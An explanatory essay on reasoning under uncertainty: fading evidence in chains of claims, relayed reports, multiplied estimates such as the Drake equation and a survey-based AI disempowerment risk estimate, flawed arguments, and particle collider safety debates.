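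Atkinson and Peijnenburg give an example of each. In the first chain, the losses, counted back from the conclusion, are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These add up to infinity, and the conclusion's probability settles at 3/4 whatever the probability of the first claim. In the second chain, the losses are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum. At least half the first claim's influence remains however long this chain becomes, and the conclusion's probability approaches 3/8 plus half the probability of the first claim. They consider chains of the second kind exceptional because the links must get very close to strict equivalence further back in the chain.

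Real chains are finite, so how much of the starting point's influence survives depends on how much each link loses and how many links there are. If a − b is 0.999, about 90% of that influence remains after a hundred links. Computers can copy a file through thousands of machines without losing anything that matters, because they check each copy and repeat it if it contains errors. Few steps in an argument about future technology or human institutions are nearly as reliable.

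### A limit on the accumulated error

The fading of the start also limits how far errors in the links can accumulate. Suppose an analyst misjudges both a and b by at most e at each step. Her error about the next claim then has two sources. One is her misjudgement of the link itself. Because p′ is a weighted average of a and b, this contributes at most e. The other is her existing error about the earlier claim, which the step multiplies by a − b. If E is the existing error and E′ the new one, then:

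E′ ≤ e + (a − b)E

If she starts with the correct probability for the first claim, her error after one step is at most e. After two steps it is at most e + (a − b)e, and after three it is at most e + (a − b)e + (a − b)²e. Each added term is smaller than the last by the same factor, so the total never exceeds:

e / (1 − a + b)

With a at 0.9, b at 0.2 and e at 0.05, the limit is 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17, for a chain of any length. Any error about the first claim adds to this, but each step shrinks that error to 0.7 times its previous size.

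No tighter limit on the error is possible without further assumptions. If the analyst sets a and b 0.05 too high, at 0.95 and 0.25, she gets a long-run probability of 0.833, which is too high by the full 0.167. If she sets both 0.05 too low, she gets 0.5. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so with a too high and b too low she gets 0.75. Atkinson and Peijnenburg find the range the same way for links that are all alike, by calculating the long-run probability once with the lowest plausible values of a and b and once with the highest.

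Because of this result, an analyst can also stop partway back along a chain. If she knows the links but knows nothing about the first claim, she can calculate the conclusion's probability once as if that claim were true and once as if it were false. The actual probability must lie between the two. In the example, seven links are enough to fix it to within about 0.04 either way. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suggest deciding in advance how much accuracy is needed and tracing the reasons back only that far.

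This limit is much less useful when the conclusion is very improbable, because it applies to the absolute error. Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.001. The conclusion's long-run probability is then about one in a hundred. If b is really 0.002, it is about one in fifty. An error of 0.001 in b has made the estimate wrong by a factor of two, and the guaranteed limit on the error is as large as the estimate.

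The analyst also has to supply a value for e. A biologist can measure a and b by counting bacteria, but for most steps in an argument about an unprecedented catastrophe, e is one more judgement. She can use the formula to calculate how much her misjudgements could affect the result, assuming they are no larger than she supposes.

### The price of bounded error

The same quantity, a − b, determines both how much of the original evidence survives and how far errors accumulate. A low value makes the chain forget its errors quickly, but it makes it forget its evidence just as quickly. The following illustration shows the trade-off over ten steps:

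| a − b | Influence of the start after ten steps | Largest error after ten steps | Largest error after any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 2.0 × e | 2 × e |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3.2 × e | 3.3 × e |
| 0.9 | 35% | 6.5 × e | 10 × e |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9.6 × e | 100 × e |

In the bottom row, the steps preserve nearly all the evidence, and the total error is close to the sum of the errors in each step, as in the sum-of-doubts rule. In the top row, the total error is never more than twice the error in a single step, but the evidence has almost no effect on the conclusion.

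A long argument can therefore reach a stable answer whether or not the evidence supports it. Suppose two analysts begin with opposite readings of the same laboratory data, and each reasons through ten steps with a at 0.9 and b at 0.2. Both end up with a probability of about two-thirds. They agree only because they made the same assumptions about the steps, though they might take their agreement as confirmation. New laboratory data would hardly change either figure, so the analysts could not use it to discover an error in those assumptions.

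The analysts would have to shorten the chain or make its links more reliable for distant evidence to matter. They could also look for evidence that bears directly on a later claim. With these figures, learning whether the ninth of ten claims is true can change the probability of the tenth by 0.7, compared with 0.04 for learning whether the first is true.

### When a claim depends on more than the one before it

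Following evidence through a chain in this way assumes that each claim depends only on the one before it, which statisticians call the Markov condition. Atkinson and Peijnenburg point out that their analysis doesn't need this assumption. The rule of total probability gives the correct probability for each claim however the claims are related, as long as the analyst has the right overall values of a and b.

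The assumption matters when somebody learns that the first claim is true and wants to know what follows. She can keep using the same a and b at the later steps only if the first claim affects the later claims solely through the ones in between. In a case Atkinson and Peijnenburg take from Germund Hesslow, birth control pills directly raise a woman's risk of thrombosis, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. An analyst who considered only the chain from pills to pregnancy to thrombosis would conclude that the pills are purely protective.

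A shortcut of this kind can keep early evidence relevant however long the chain is. If the last person in a line of messengers also overheard the original message, the number of people in between hardly matters. Shortcuts can also spread a mistake. If one faulty data set affects every step of a risk assessment, discovering the fault should change the analyst's view of all the steps at once, and the discovery's influence will not fade as the formula predicts.

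### Evidence known only through reports

Much of the evidence in a risk assessment reaches the analyst second-hand. A technician reads an instrument, a manager summarises the technician's log, and a regulator summarises what the manager wrote. David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, studied reasoning from such reports, which he called "cascaded inference". He separated an event from the report that it happened. The analyst has to ask how often the source reports the event when it has happened, and how often when it hasn't.

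The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a warning sign appears at 99% of dangerous plants and 1% of safe ones. Seeing it favours the hypothesis that a plant is dangerous by 99 to 1.

Suppose the analyst relies on a messenger who is right 90% of the time about whether the sign appeared. At a dangerous plant, the messenger reports the sign with probability 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.892. At a safe plant, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.108. The report therefore favours danger by only about 8.3 to 1. If that messenger tells a second, equally reliable one, who tells a third, the ratio falls to about 4.4 and then 3.0.

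The next table extends this illustration. The third column shows what happens to a perfect sign, which appears at every dangerous plant and no safe one. The last column gives the probability that a plant is dangerous after a report of the original, imperfect sign, assuming one plant in a thousand is dangerous.

| Relays | Strength of the original sign | Strength of a perfect sign | Probability of danger |
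|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | Conclusive | 9.0% |
| 1 | 8.3 to 1 | 9.0 to 1 | 0.82% |
| 2 | 4.4 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 | 0.44% |
| 3 | 3.0 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.12% |

Evidence passed from person to person loses most of its strength at the first relay. Even conclusive evidence favors a claim by no more than 9 to 1 after passing through someone who is right nine times in ten, because that person is one-ninth as likely to report falsely as truly. After ten such relays, the report is nearly worthless. Someone who hears it should believe roughly what she did before, unlike the gambler with the accumulator bet, who should expect to lose. Psychologists have tested whether people discount second-hand evidence enough.

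The loss also depends on how rare the sign is, which can't be read from the likelihood ratio alone. Suppose a different sign appears at 9.9% of dangerous plants and 0.1% of safe ones. Seeing it directly still gives a likelihood ratio of 99 to 1, but one report from the same messenger gives only about 1.8 to 1. The sign is so uncommon that most reports of it are false alarms, even at dangerous plants.

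When a sign is rare, avoiding false alarms is therefore far more important than avoiding misses. If a messenger overlooked the sign half the time, but reported it only once in a thousand times when it was absent, the messenger's report would be evidence worth about 34 to 1. A single figure for a source's accuracy doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. Warnings of catastrophe often describe events that, like this sign, are rare even when the danger is real.

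These calculations assume that a messenger's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the plant is dangerous. Suppose faults occur at 60% of dangerous plants and 30% of safe ones, but managers of dangerous plants bribe inspectors. The inspectors report only 20% of the faults at dangerous plants and 90% of those at safe ones, and they never invent faults. They therefore report a fault at 12% of dangerous plants and 27% of safe ones, so a reported fault is evidence that the plant is safe.

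Separate lines of reporting can recover some of the lost strength. Millican notes that further independent witnesses usually make a claim more probable, even if each is only slightly more likely than not to tell the truth. In the example with the common warning sign, one report that has passed through three messengers is worth 3.0 to 1. Two such reports, each through its own three messengers, are together worth about 8.8 to 1, slightly more than one report from a single messenger. But the two lines must be separate all the way back to the sign, and an analyst who sees only the final summaries may be unable to tell whether they are.

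## How errors grow when a risk estimate multiplies uncertain quantities

When a risk estimate multiplies several uncertain quantities, an error in one changes the result by the same factor unless an error in another happens to offset it. The final uncertainty therefore depends on how often the errors offset one another. In a chain of claims, by contrast, each imperfect step shrinks the errors made before it.

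### Adding errors on a logarithmic scale

When a risk estimate multiplies several quantities, their error ratios multiply too, so the logarithm of the total error is the sum of the logarithms of the separate errors. In base 10, a figure ten times too high adds 1 to this sum, one ten times too low subtracts 1, and one three times too high adds about 0.48.

Multiplying estimates adds their errors on a logarithmic scale. Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of their number. Suppose an analyst multiplies five factors and is 90% confident, for each, that the true value lies between a third of her figure and three times it. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is about 0.48. If the errors are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the 90% range for the product extends √5 × 0.48, or about 1.07, either way on the logarithmic scale, which is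 a factor of about 12. If the errors are perfectly correlated, they add in full and the range extends by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, either way.

If the estimated annual risk is 1 in 10,000, the first range runs from 1 in 117,000 to 1 in 860, and the second from 1 in 2.4 million to 1 in 41.

The calculation adds the squares of the logarithmic ranges, so the least certain quantity contributes most to the uncertainty of the product. If four quantities are each uncertain by a factor of 3 and a fifth by a factor of 100, their product is uncertain by a factor of 164. Learning the first four exactly would reduce this only to 100, while narrowing the fifth to a factor of 10 would reduce it to 24.

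### When factors share a source of error

Real errors usually fall between the two extremes. Correlation measures how closely two errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always match. If every pair of the five errors has correlation r, the range for the product is 3 raised to the power √(5 + 20r):

| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty in the product, either way |
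|---|---|
| 0 | 12 times |
| 0.1 | 18 times |
| 0.2 | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 70 times |
| 0.8 | 154 times |
| 1 | 243 times |

A correlation of 0.2 between the errors, which an analyst could easily overlook, more than doubles the range. This effect grows with the number of factors. With ten factors, the same correlation widens the range from 32 times either way, for independent errors, to about 335 times.

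Shared errors arise when one expert supplies several of the figures, or when several figures come from the same data. Linked errors can also offset each other. An analyst who counts near misses as laboratory accidents will overestimate the accident rate but underestimate the fraction of accidents in which something escapes.

### Limits for an unknown correlation

An analyst who does not know how the errors are related can still calculate limits on the result. Interval arithmetic takes the lowest and highest value of each quantity and returns the lowest and highest possible result. For a product of positive quantities, these are the product of all the lowest values and the product of all the highest. Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, describe the traditional method as placing no restriction on which values can occur together, which they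 distinguish from assuming independence.

In the example, interval arithmetic gives a range of a factor of 243 in either direction, but this range is guaranteed to contain the true result only if all five input ranges contain their true values. Each has a 10% chance of missing, so by the sum-of-doubts rule the chance that all five are right could be as low as 50%.

Interval arithmetic also ignores any knowledge of which values within a range are likely. Probability bounds analysis uses that knowledge by taking probability boxes as inputs, which give a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a quantity is no greater than each possible value. A box for a pump's lifetime might give a 1% to 4% chance that it fails within a year and a 10% to 30% chance that it fails within five. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003),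 a report for Sandia National Laboratories, reviews ways to build such boxes from data or theory and to combine boxes from sources that disagree.

The output is another box, which bounds the probability that the result exceeds any given level. The method gives the same answer as interval arithmetic when the analyst knows only ranges, and the same answer as a simulation when she knows every distribution and how the quantities depend on one another. *Rough but ready tools for calculations under variability and uncertainty* (Ferson, 2007) places the method between ordinary probability theory, which can lead people to claim more than they know, and interval analysis, which can lead them to claim less than they know.

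The limits can be wider than perfect correlation would suggest. For two of the factors above, each with a 5% chance of being more than three times its central value, the product has a 5% chance of being more than 4.7 times its central value if the factors are independent. That threshold rises to 9 times if they are perfectly correlated, and could be as high as 13.7 times with no assumption about dependence. The product can exceed 13.7 times its central value only if at least one factor exceeds 3.7 times its own. Each factor has a 2.5% chance of doing so, so the chance that at least one does is at most 5%.

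Bounds of this kind are often too wide to guide a decision. Suppose a laboratory's containment has a 1% to 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the emergency response has a 10% to 30% chance of failing when called on. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is between 0.1% and 1.5%. If nothing is known about their dependence, the chance is between zero and 5%. Those limits hold even if the 10% to 30% is an average over all emergencies and a containment failure is the worst kind. A regulator who tolerates a risk of up to 2% could approve the laboratory if she knew the failures were independent, but she could not decide from the wider bounds alone. She could still learn from them that her decision depends on whether the failures are related, and look for evidence about that. If the upper limit had been below 2%, she could have approved the laboratory without that evidence.

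Interval arithmetic can make the range of an estimate wider than necessary. If the same uncertain population figure multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of a fraction, it cancels out. Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as separate quantities, so dividing a population of between 1 and 3 million by itself gives a range from a third to 3 instead of exactly 1. Ferson and Kreinovich propose restricting which values can be paired, so that the calculation accounts for known relationships like this one.

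### Multiplying best guesses

Many estimates give no range and multiply one best guess for each factor. A best guess may be the mean (the probability-weighted average of all possible values), the median (the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below) or the mode (the most likely value). The three are equal for a quantity that follows a bell curve, but they differ for a log-normal quantity (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) because it has a long tail of high values.

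For each of the five factors, the mean is 1.25 times the median and the mode is 0.64 times the median. These differences are small, but multiplication magnifies them. If the errors are independent, the mean of the product is 3.1 times its median, and the mode is about a ninth of its median. Three analysts with the same beliefs about every factor could therefore report an annual risk of 1 in 93,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 3,300, depending on whether they multiplied modes, medians or means.

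Correlation makes the gap larger. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the median of the product stays where it was, but the mean rises to 28 times the median. An analyst who carefully multiplied the five means would get only 3.1 times the median, an underestimate by a factor of nine. (Log-normal distributions are only approximate for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.)

### The Drake equation

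The best-known example of multiplying best guesses concerns life on other planets. The Drake equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, as a product of seven factors:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R\* is the number of stars formed each year, f_p the fraction with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, the fraction of those on which it becomes intelligent, and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Many published estimates of N are large, yet nobody has found any sign of another civilisation, a conflict known as the Fermi paradox.

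Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, trace the paradox to the use of single figures for uncertain quantities. In their simplified example, the probability that a civilisation arises around a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a probability of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then contain about 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it contains none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range many times, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but in the simulation many galaxies have few or none and some have a great many.

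They then analyzed the real equation in two ways. First, they collected published estimates of each factor, then repeatedly picked one at random for each and multiplied them. Second, they set their own range for each factor based on current scientific knowledge.

| | Published estimates, recombined | Authors' own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median of N | 100 | 0.32 |
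| Probability that N is below 1 | 30% | 52% |
| Probability that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

An empty galaxy is therefore unsurprising, even though the mean of N is in the tens of millions.

Nearly all of the second result comes from one factor, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Nobody knows how fast chemical reactions produce life, or in what volume of material they could do so, and the volume alone is uncertain by a factor of at least 10²⁰. Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate at which life begins a standard deviation (a typical distance from the centre) of 50 powers of ten. Even when they set every other factor to its most optimistic published value, they found a 41% probability that N is below 1. Their conclusion depends on their judgement that the range for this rate should be so wide, though raising its centre by ten powers of ten made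 little difference.

Recombining published estimates can also count the same obstacle twice. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which requirements belong under "habitable" and which under "life begins". Someone with a strict definition of habitable will give a low figure for habitable planets and a high one for life beginning on them. Combining that low figure with another author's low figure for life beginning makes an empty galaxy look more likely than either author thinks.

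Evidence about a product can affect its factors very unevenly. In this case, learning that the sky is silent lowers the estimate of N, mostly by lowering the estimate of the least certain factor, the fraction of planets with life. The median for that fraction falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on how strong the evidence from silence is, while the median lifetime of civilisations falls by at most about half. On this analysis, the silence is very weak evidence that civilisations soon destroy themselves, as some people have concluded from it, because it is much better explained by life being rare.

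### The same method applied to AI risk

A health economist who entered an online essay contest recombined survey answers in the same way to estimate the risk that out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. The economist adapted a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which six steps must all happen for disempowerment to occur, and surveyed 42 readers of online forums, including 14 self-described experts. The economist then drew one answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times.

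Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability to odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't), multiplies the odds, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back to a probability. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of the results was 9.65%.

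If we take the simulation's results at face value, the lower figure cannot be the probability of catastrophe. The simulation gives a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. As one reader commented on the essay, that possibility alone contributes at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability.

Mixing different people's answers also causes a problem for the arithmetic mean. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps a probability of 10% and another gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If each step's answer is instead drawn at random from either person, the average falls to 2.6%, because most combinations include several of the first person's low figures. In the real survey, multiplying each respondent's own six answers gave an average of 17.3%, compared with 9.65% after mixing (the comparison is approximate because some answers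 were missing). The economist accepted that correlation between answers was the method's greatest weakness, but found it modest and expected low-risk results to remain common.

Another reader objected that disagreement between respondents is not the same as each respondent's uncertainty. One respondent might think survival depends on the toss of a coin. Another might think that controlling AI is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Both would answer 50%. Surveying only people like the first would produce the same spread of results as surveying only people like the second, although the second group thinks we may already be nearly safe or nearly doomed. Respondents could not give a range, so the survey's spread measures only how much they disagreed. Forty-two people who all gave the same answers would have produced no spread, however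 unsure each was.

### Which mean a decision needs

The arithmetic mean is the right figure for a decision about a single event. Suppose half of a country's 1,000 dams have a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year and half have a 1 in 10,000 chance, and nobody can tell which are which. About five dams will fail each year, so an insurer should charge each owner for a risk of about 1 in 200, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is 1 in 1,000, and an insurer that charged for that risk would collect about a fifth of what it needed to pay claims.

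Combining several people's final forecasts of the same event is a different task. Some forecasters prefer to use the geometric mean of odds, which its advocates report has outperformed simple averaging in large comparisons. The result is still one forecast, and someone unsure which of several risk levels is correct should average them arithmetically.

The mean is not enough when one unknown rate applies to many trials. If a dam is equally likely to be of either kind and is repaired after each failure, it has about a 55% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 years. Using the mean rate for every year gives more than 99%. The question about the galaxy has this form because billions of stars share the same unknown factors, so replacing single figures with distributions changed the answer greatly. A permanent AI catastrophe can happen only once, so the mean is enough for estimating its overall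 probability.

The distribution still matters for deciding what to investigate. The economist argued that a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different policies, so it would be worth finding out which one we live in. Similarly, an owner of several dams with an average risk of 1 in 200 might buy insurance, but if an inspection identified the dangerous dams, she could repair those and leave the others alone.

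A mean also depends heavily on the high values, which are usually the hardest to estimate. In the example of five independent factors, the highest 5% of possible values account for 44% of the mean. Capping those values at the top of the 90% range would lower the mean by a quarter and leave the median unchanged.

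## The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Ranges and distributions account for uncertainty about the quantities in a calculation, but not for mistakes in the reasoning behind it. An analyst may have left out a factor, relied on a false theory, or made an arithmetic error. For a common hazard this hardly matters, because the risk is much larger than any extra risk from a mistake. But if the analyst estimates the risk at one in a billion, the chance of a mistake may be a million times larger.

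### Adding the risk that remains if the argument fails

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound. The rule of total probability then gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

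The report gives only P(X|A). Suppose that figure is one in a billion, and a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes one in a million to the total risk, and the possibility of a sound one contributes just under one in a billion, so the total is about a thousand times the reported risk. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

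Concluding that the catastrophe is impossible only sets P(X|A) to zero and leaves the second term unchanged. The same doubts about the argument would hardly change a reported risk of 10%. Ord and colleagues add that the correction is worth making only when the stakes are very high. An extra one in a million chance can be ignored for a house fire, but not for an event that would kill a billion people.

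*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, describes an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Someone with no other information should be much less confident, because more than one political model in a billion has a bug that invalidates its forecast, and more than one time in a billion, staff will publish the candidates' figures swapped.

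### The worst case

The hardest quantity to estimate is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. A worst-case bound avoids the problem by setting it to 1, as if every flaw led to catastrophe:

P(X) ≤ P(X|A) × P(A) + P(not A)

The first term cannot be negative, so this limit never falls below P(not A), the probability that the argument is wrong. If that probability is one in a thousand, a calculated risk of one in a million gives a limit of 0.001001. Reducing the calculated risk to one in 10⁴⁰ lowers the limit only to 0.001. To guarantee a risk below one in a billion this way, an analyst would have to be wrong in fewer than one in a billion such arguments, and nobody has a record that could show this.

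The bound is usually far too pessimistic because, as with the engineer's dam, a flawed case for safety does not cause the disaster. A more realistic assumption is that someone who discovers a flaw goes back to whatever she believed before she heard the argument. If she gave the catastrophe a probability of q beforehand, the formula becomes:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + q × P(not A)

Her probability therefore cannot fall below q × P(not A). The LessWrong essay reaches the same conclusion that if someone is only 99% sure an argument is sound, it can lower their probability by at most a factor of about a hundred. If q was one in a million, her probability is still at least one in 100 million, even if the argument implies a risk of one in 10²⁰.

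### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts. T is the claim that the background theories are adequate, M that the model built from them is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

P(C) is unconditional because they assume that the calculation is equally likely to be correct whether or not the theory and model fit the world. They require a theory to be adequate rather than true. Newton's mechanics, for example, is false in detail but accurate enough to predict most asteroid paths. An astronomer estimating the chance of an impact starts with Newton's theory, builds a model from the asteroid's position, speed and mass, deciding which other planets to include, and then does the calculation.

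Suppose the doubts are 0.001 for the theory, 0.01 for the model and 0.005 for the calculation. P(A) is then 0.984, so the total doubt is 0.016, almost exactly the sum of the three. Most of it comes from the model, and repeating the calculation would not reduce that part.

Each kind of failure has happened in practice. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

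People who check an argument often check only one of these parts. Gwern's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* includes the mathematician Richard Hamming's account of checking a calculation of the chance that a test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The arithmetic seemed correct to Hamming, but he could not vouch for the formulas describing how oxygen and nitrogen would react, since nobody could have done experiments at the necessary energies. The physicist who had brought him the calculation replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

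### How often published work is wrong

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so they collected error rates from other kinds of work:

| What researchers examined | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical articles from over 5,000 journals | Articles retracted | 1 in 16,000 |
| The same articles | Estimated retractions if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
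| Drugs given in hospitals | Wrong doses | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | Flawed results | 11% |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | Spreadsheets with errors | About 88% |

Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only when the flaw is serious and other scientists notice it. But some retractions are for fraud rather than honest mistakes (honest mistakes accounted for 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002). Physicists may also make fewer errors than biomedical researchers.

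The figure for wrong doses combines several studies. In the median study, hospital staff made some kind of error in about 5% of cases, and 15% to 40% of those errors involved the dose. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check it. Ord and colleagues therefore judge one mistake per thousand simple calculations to be a reasonable rate, though they did not measure it. At that rate, an assessment with a hundred such calculations has almost a 10% chance of at least one mistake.

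The two highest rates are the least informative about whether an argument fails. Most of the flawed statistical results came from rounding or copying errors, and a spreadsheet can contain an error without affecting the answer. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, nevertheless uses the 11% figure, along with the retraction estimates, to suggest a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that a collider safety assessment is in error. He also describes the 11% as a share of articles, when it is a share of individual results.

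A more relevant example is a bug in the Java programming language's standard search routine, which went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only when searching very large lists. A program that has worked on ordinary inputs may still fail on extreme ones, and estimates of catastrophic risk often depend on extreme inputs.

Mathematics seems to offer a more comforting precedent. Gwern suggests, from a survey he admits is anecdotal, that published proofs are often wrong but their results are usually right. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal of mathematical reviews, reportedly said that most of the new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Other guesses at the error rate vary widely. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport cites an acquaintance's guess of about one in three, while another mathematician put the share of seriously flawed papers at about 1%. Olga Taussky-Todd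 spent three years correcting the collected papers of David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of his time, and could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems.

If risk assessments were like this, P(X|not A) would be small, because a flawed argument for safety would usually have a true conclusion. Sandberg doubts that they are. In a reply quoted by Gwern, he suggests that mathematicians' sense for what is true comes from long experience in their own field and may not work outside it. He sees no such sense among risk analysts, who work across several fields at once. Mathematicians can also be wrong as a group. Many built on the assumption that certain unusual geometric objects exist in infinitely many dimensions, until three mathematicians proved that none exist in dimension 254 or above.

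### The safety of particle colliders

The best-documented test of these ideas is the debate about particle colliders, which accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Critics feared three kinds of disaster. A collision might shift empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. It might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might create a black hole that would grow until it consumed the Earth.

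Physicists first argued that colliders were safe because cosmic rays have been striking the Moon and the Earth for billions of years, sometimes with more energy than any collider can reach, and both are still here. But whatever a cosmic ray creates by hitting a stationary target keeps moving at great speed and may pass straight through, while two beams that meet head-on can leave their products moving slowly enough to stay on Earth.

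In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York, a panel of physicists concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a strangelet disaster and that observations also ruled it out, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to avoid the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that hit one another in open space. Any strangelets made this way would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up in newly forming stars, where they would have changed the rate of exploding stars enough for astronomers to notice. From this, the CERN physicists calculated a risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

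Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the CERN argument. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance that the argument is flawed is about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

The physicists also misstated what their figures meant. Adrian Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the first version of the RHIC panel's paper described the CERN figure as 100 million times lower than safety required. That implies a risk 100 million times higher would be acceptable, but such a risk would be 20% a year, or a 67% chance of destroying the Earth within five years.

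In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a deeper flaw. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. They proposed a replacement argument based on when the Earth formed. If disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. From this they derived an upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion per year.

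That repair was challenged too. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* claims that it contains a "fundamental error", because it assumes catastrophes happen in a way that is implausible for most of the cases Tegmark and Bostrom discuss. For example, hostile robots spreading through space would be more likely to target existing planets than to wait aeons for new ones to form. In the longer version of their paper, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom thank three readers for finding loopholes in their first draft.

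Arguments about black holes changed even more often. According to Johnson, physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was then building, might make them if space has extra dimensions. In 2003, a CERN group replied that any such black hole would evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, which physicists widely accepted but had never observed. A year later, a pioneer of the theory questioned it. CERN then commissioned new work that did not depend on evaporation.

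*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gives several arguments that tiny black holes would be safe. The first is that they would evaporate. If they didn't, most would start with an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so the Earth's survival would show that they are harmless. The remaining danger is a black hole that neither evaporates nor keeps its charge.

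For that case, Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a black hole would grow. The rate depends on the distance below which extra dimensions would change the strength of gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to become dangerous. If it is greater, the growth could be faster, but similar black holes made by cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs, which are dense, burnt-out stars. White dwarfs at least a billion years old exist, which rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two arguments overlap and together cover every distance. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they chose the less reassuring assumption, such as the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

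They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group, which included Mangano, went further in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), writing that the stability of stars and planets shows that such collisions cannot be dangerous. According to Johnson's history of the dispute, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the argument ultimately depended on eight white dwarfs, but a CERN policy committee called the group's work "proof" of safety.

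In a talk, Mangano also mentioned a probability below one in 10⁴⁰. Johnson explains that this was the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. The figure assumes that physicists understand the star and the cosmic rays striking it correctly, so it doesn't include the chance that they are wrong about either.

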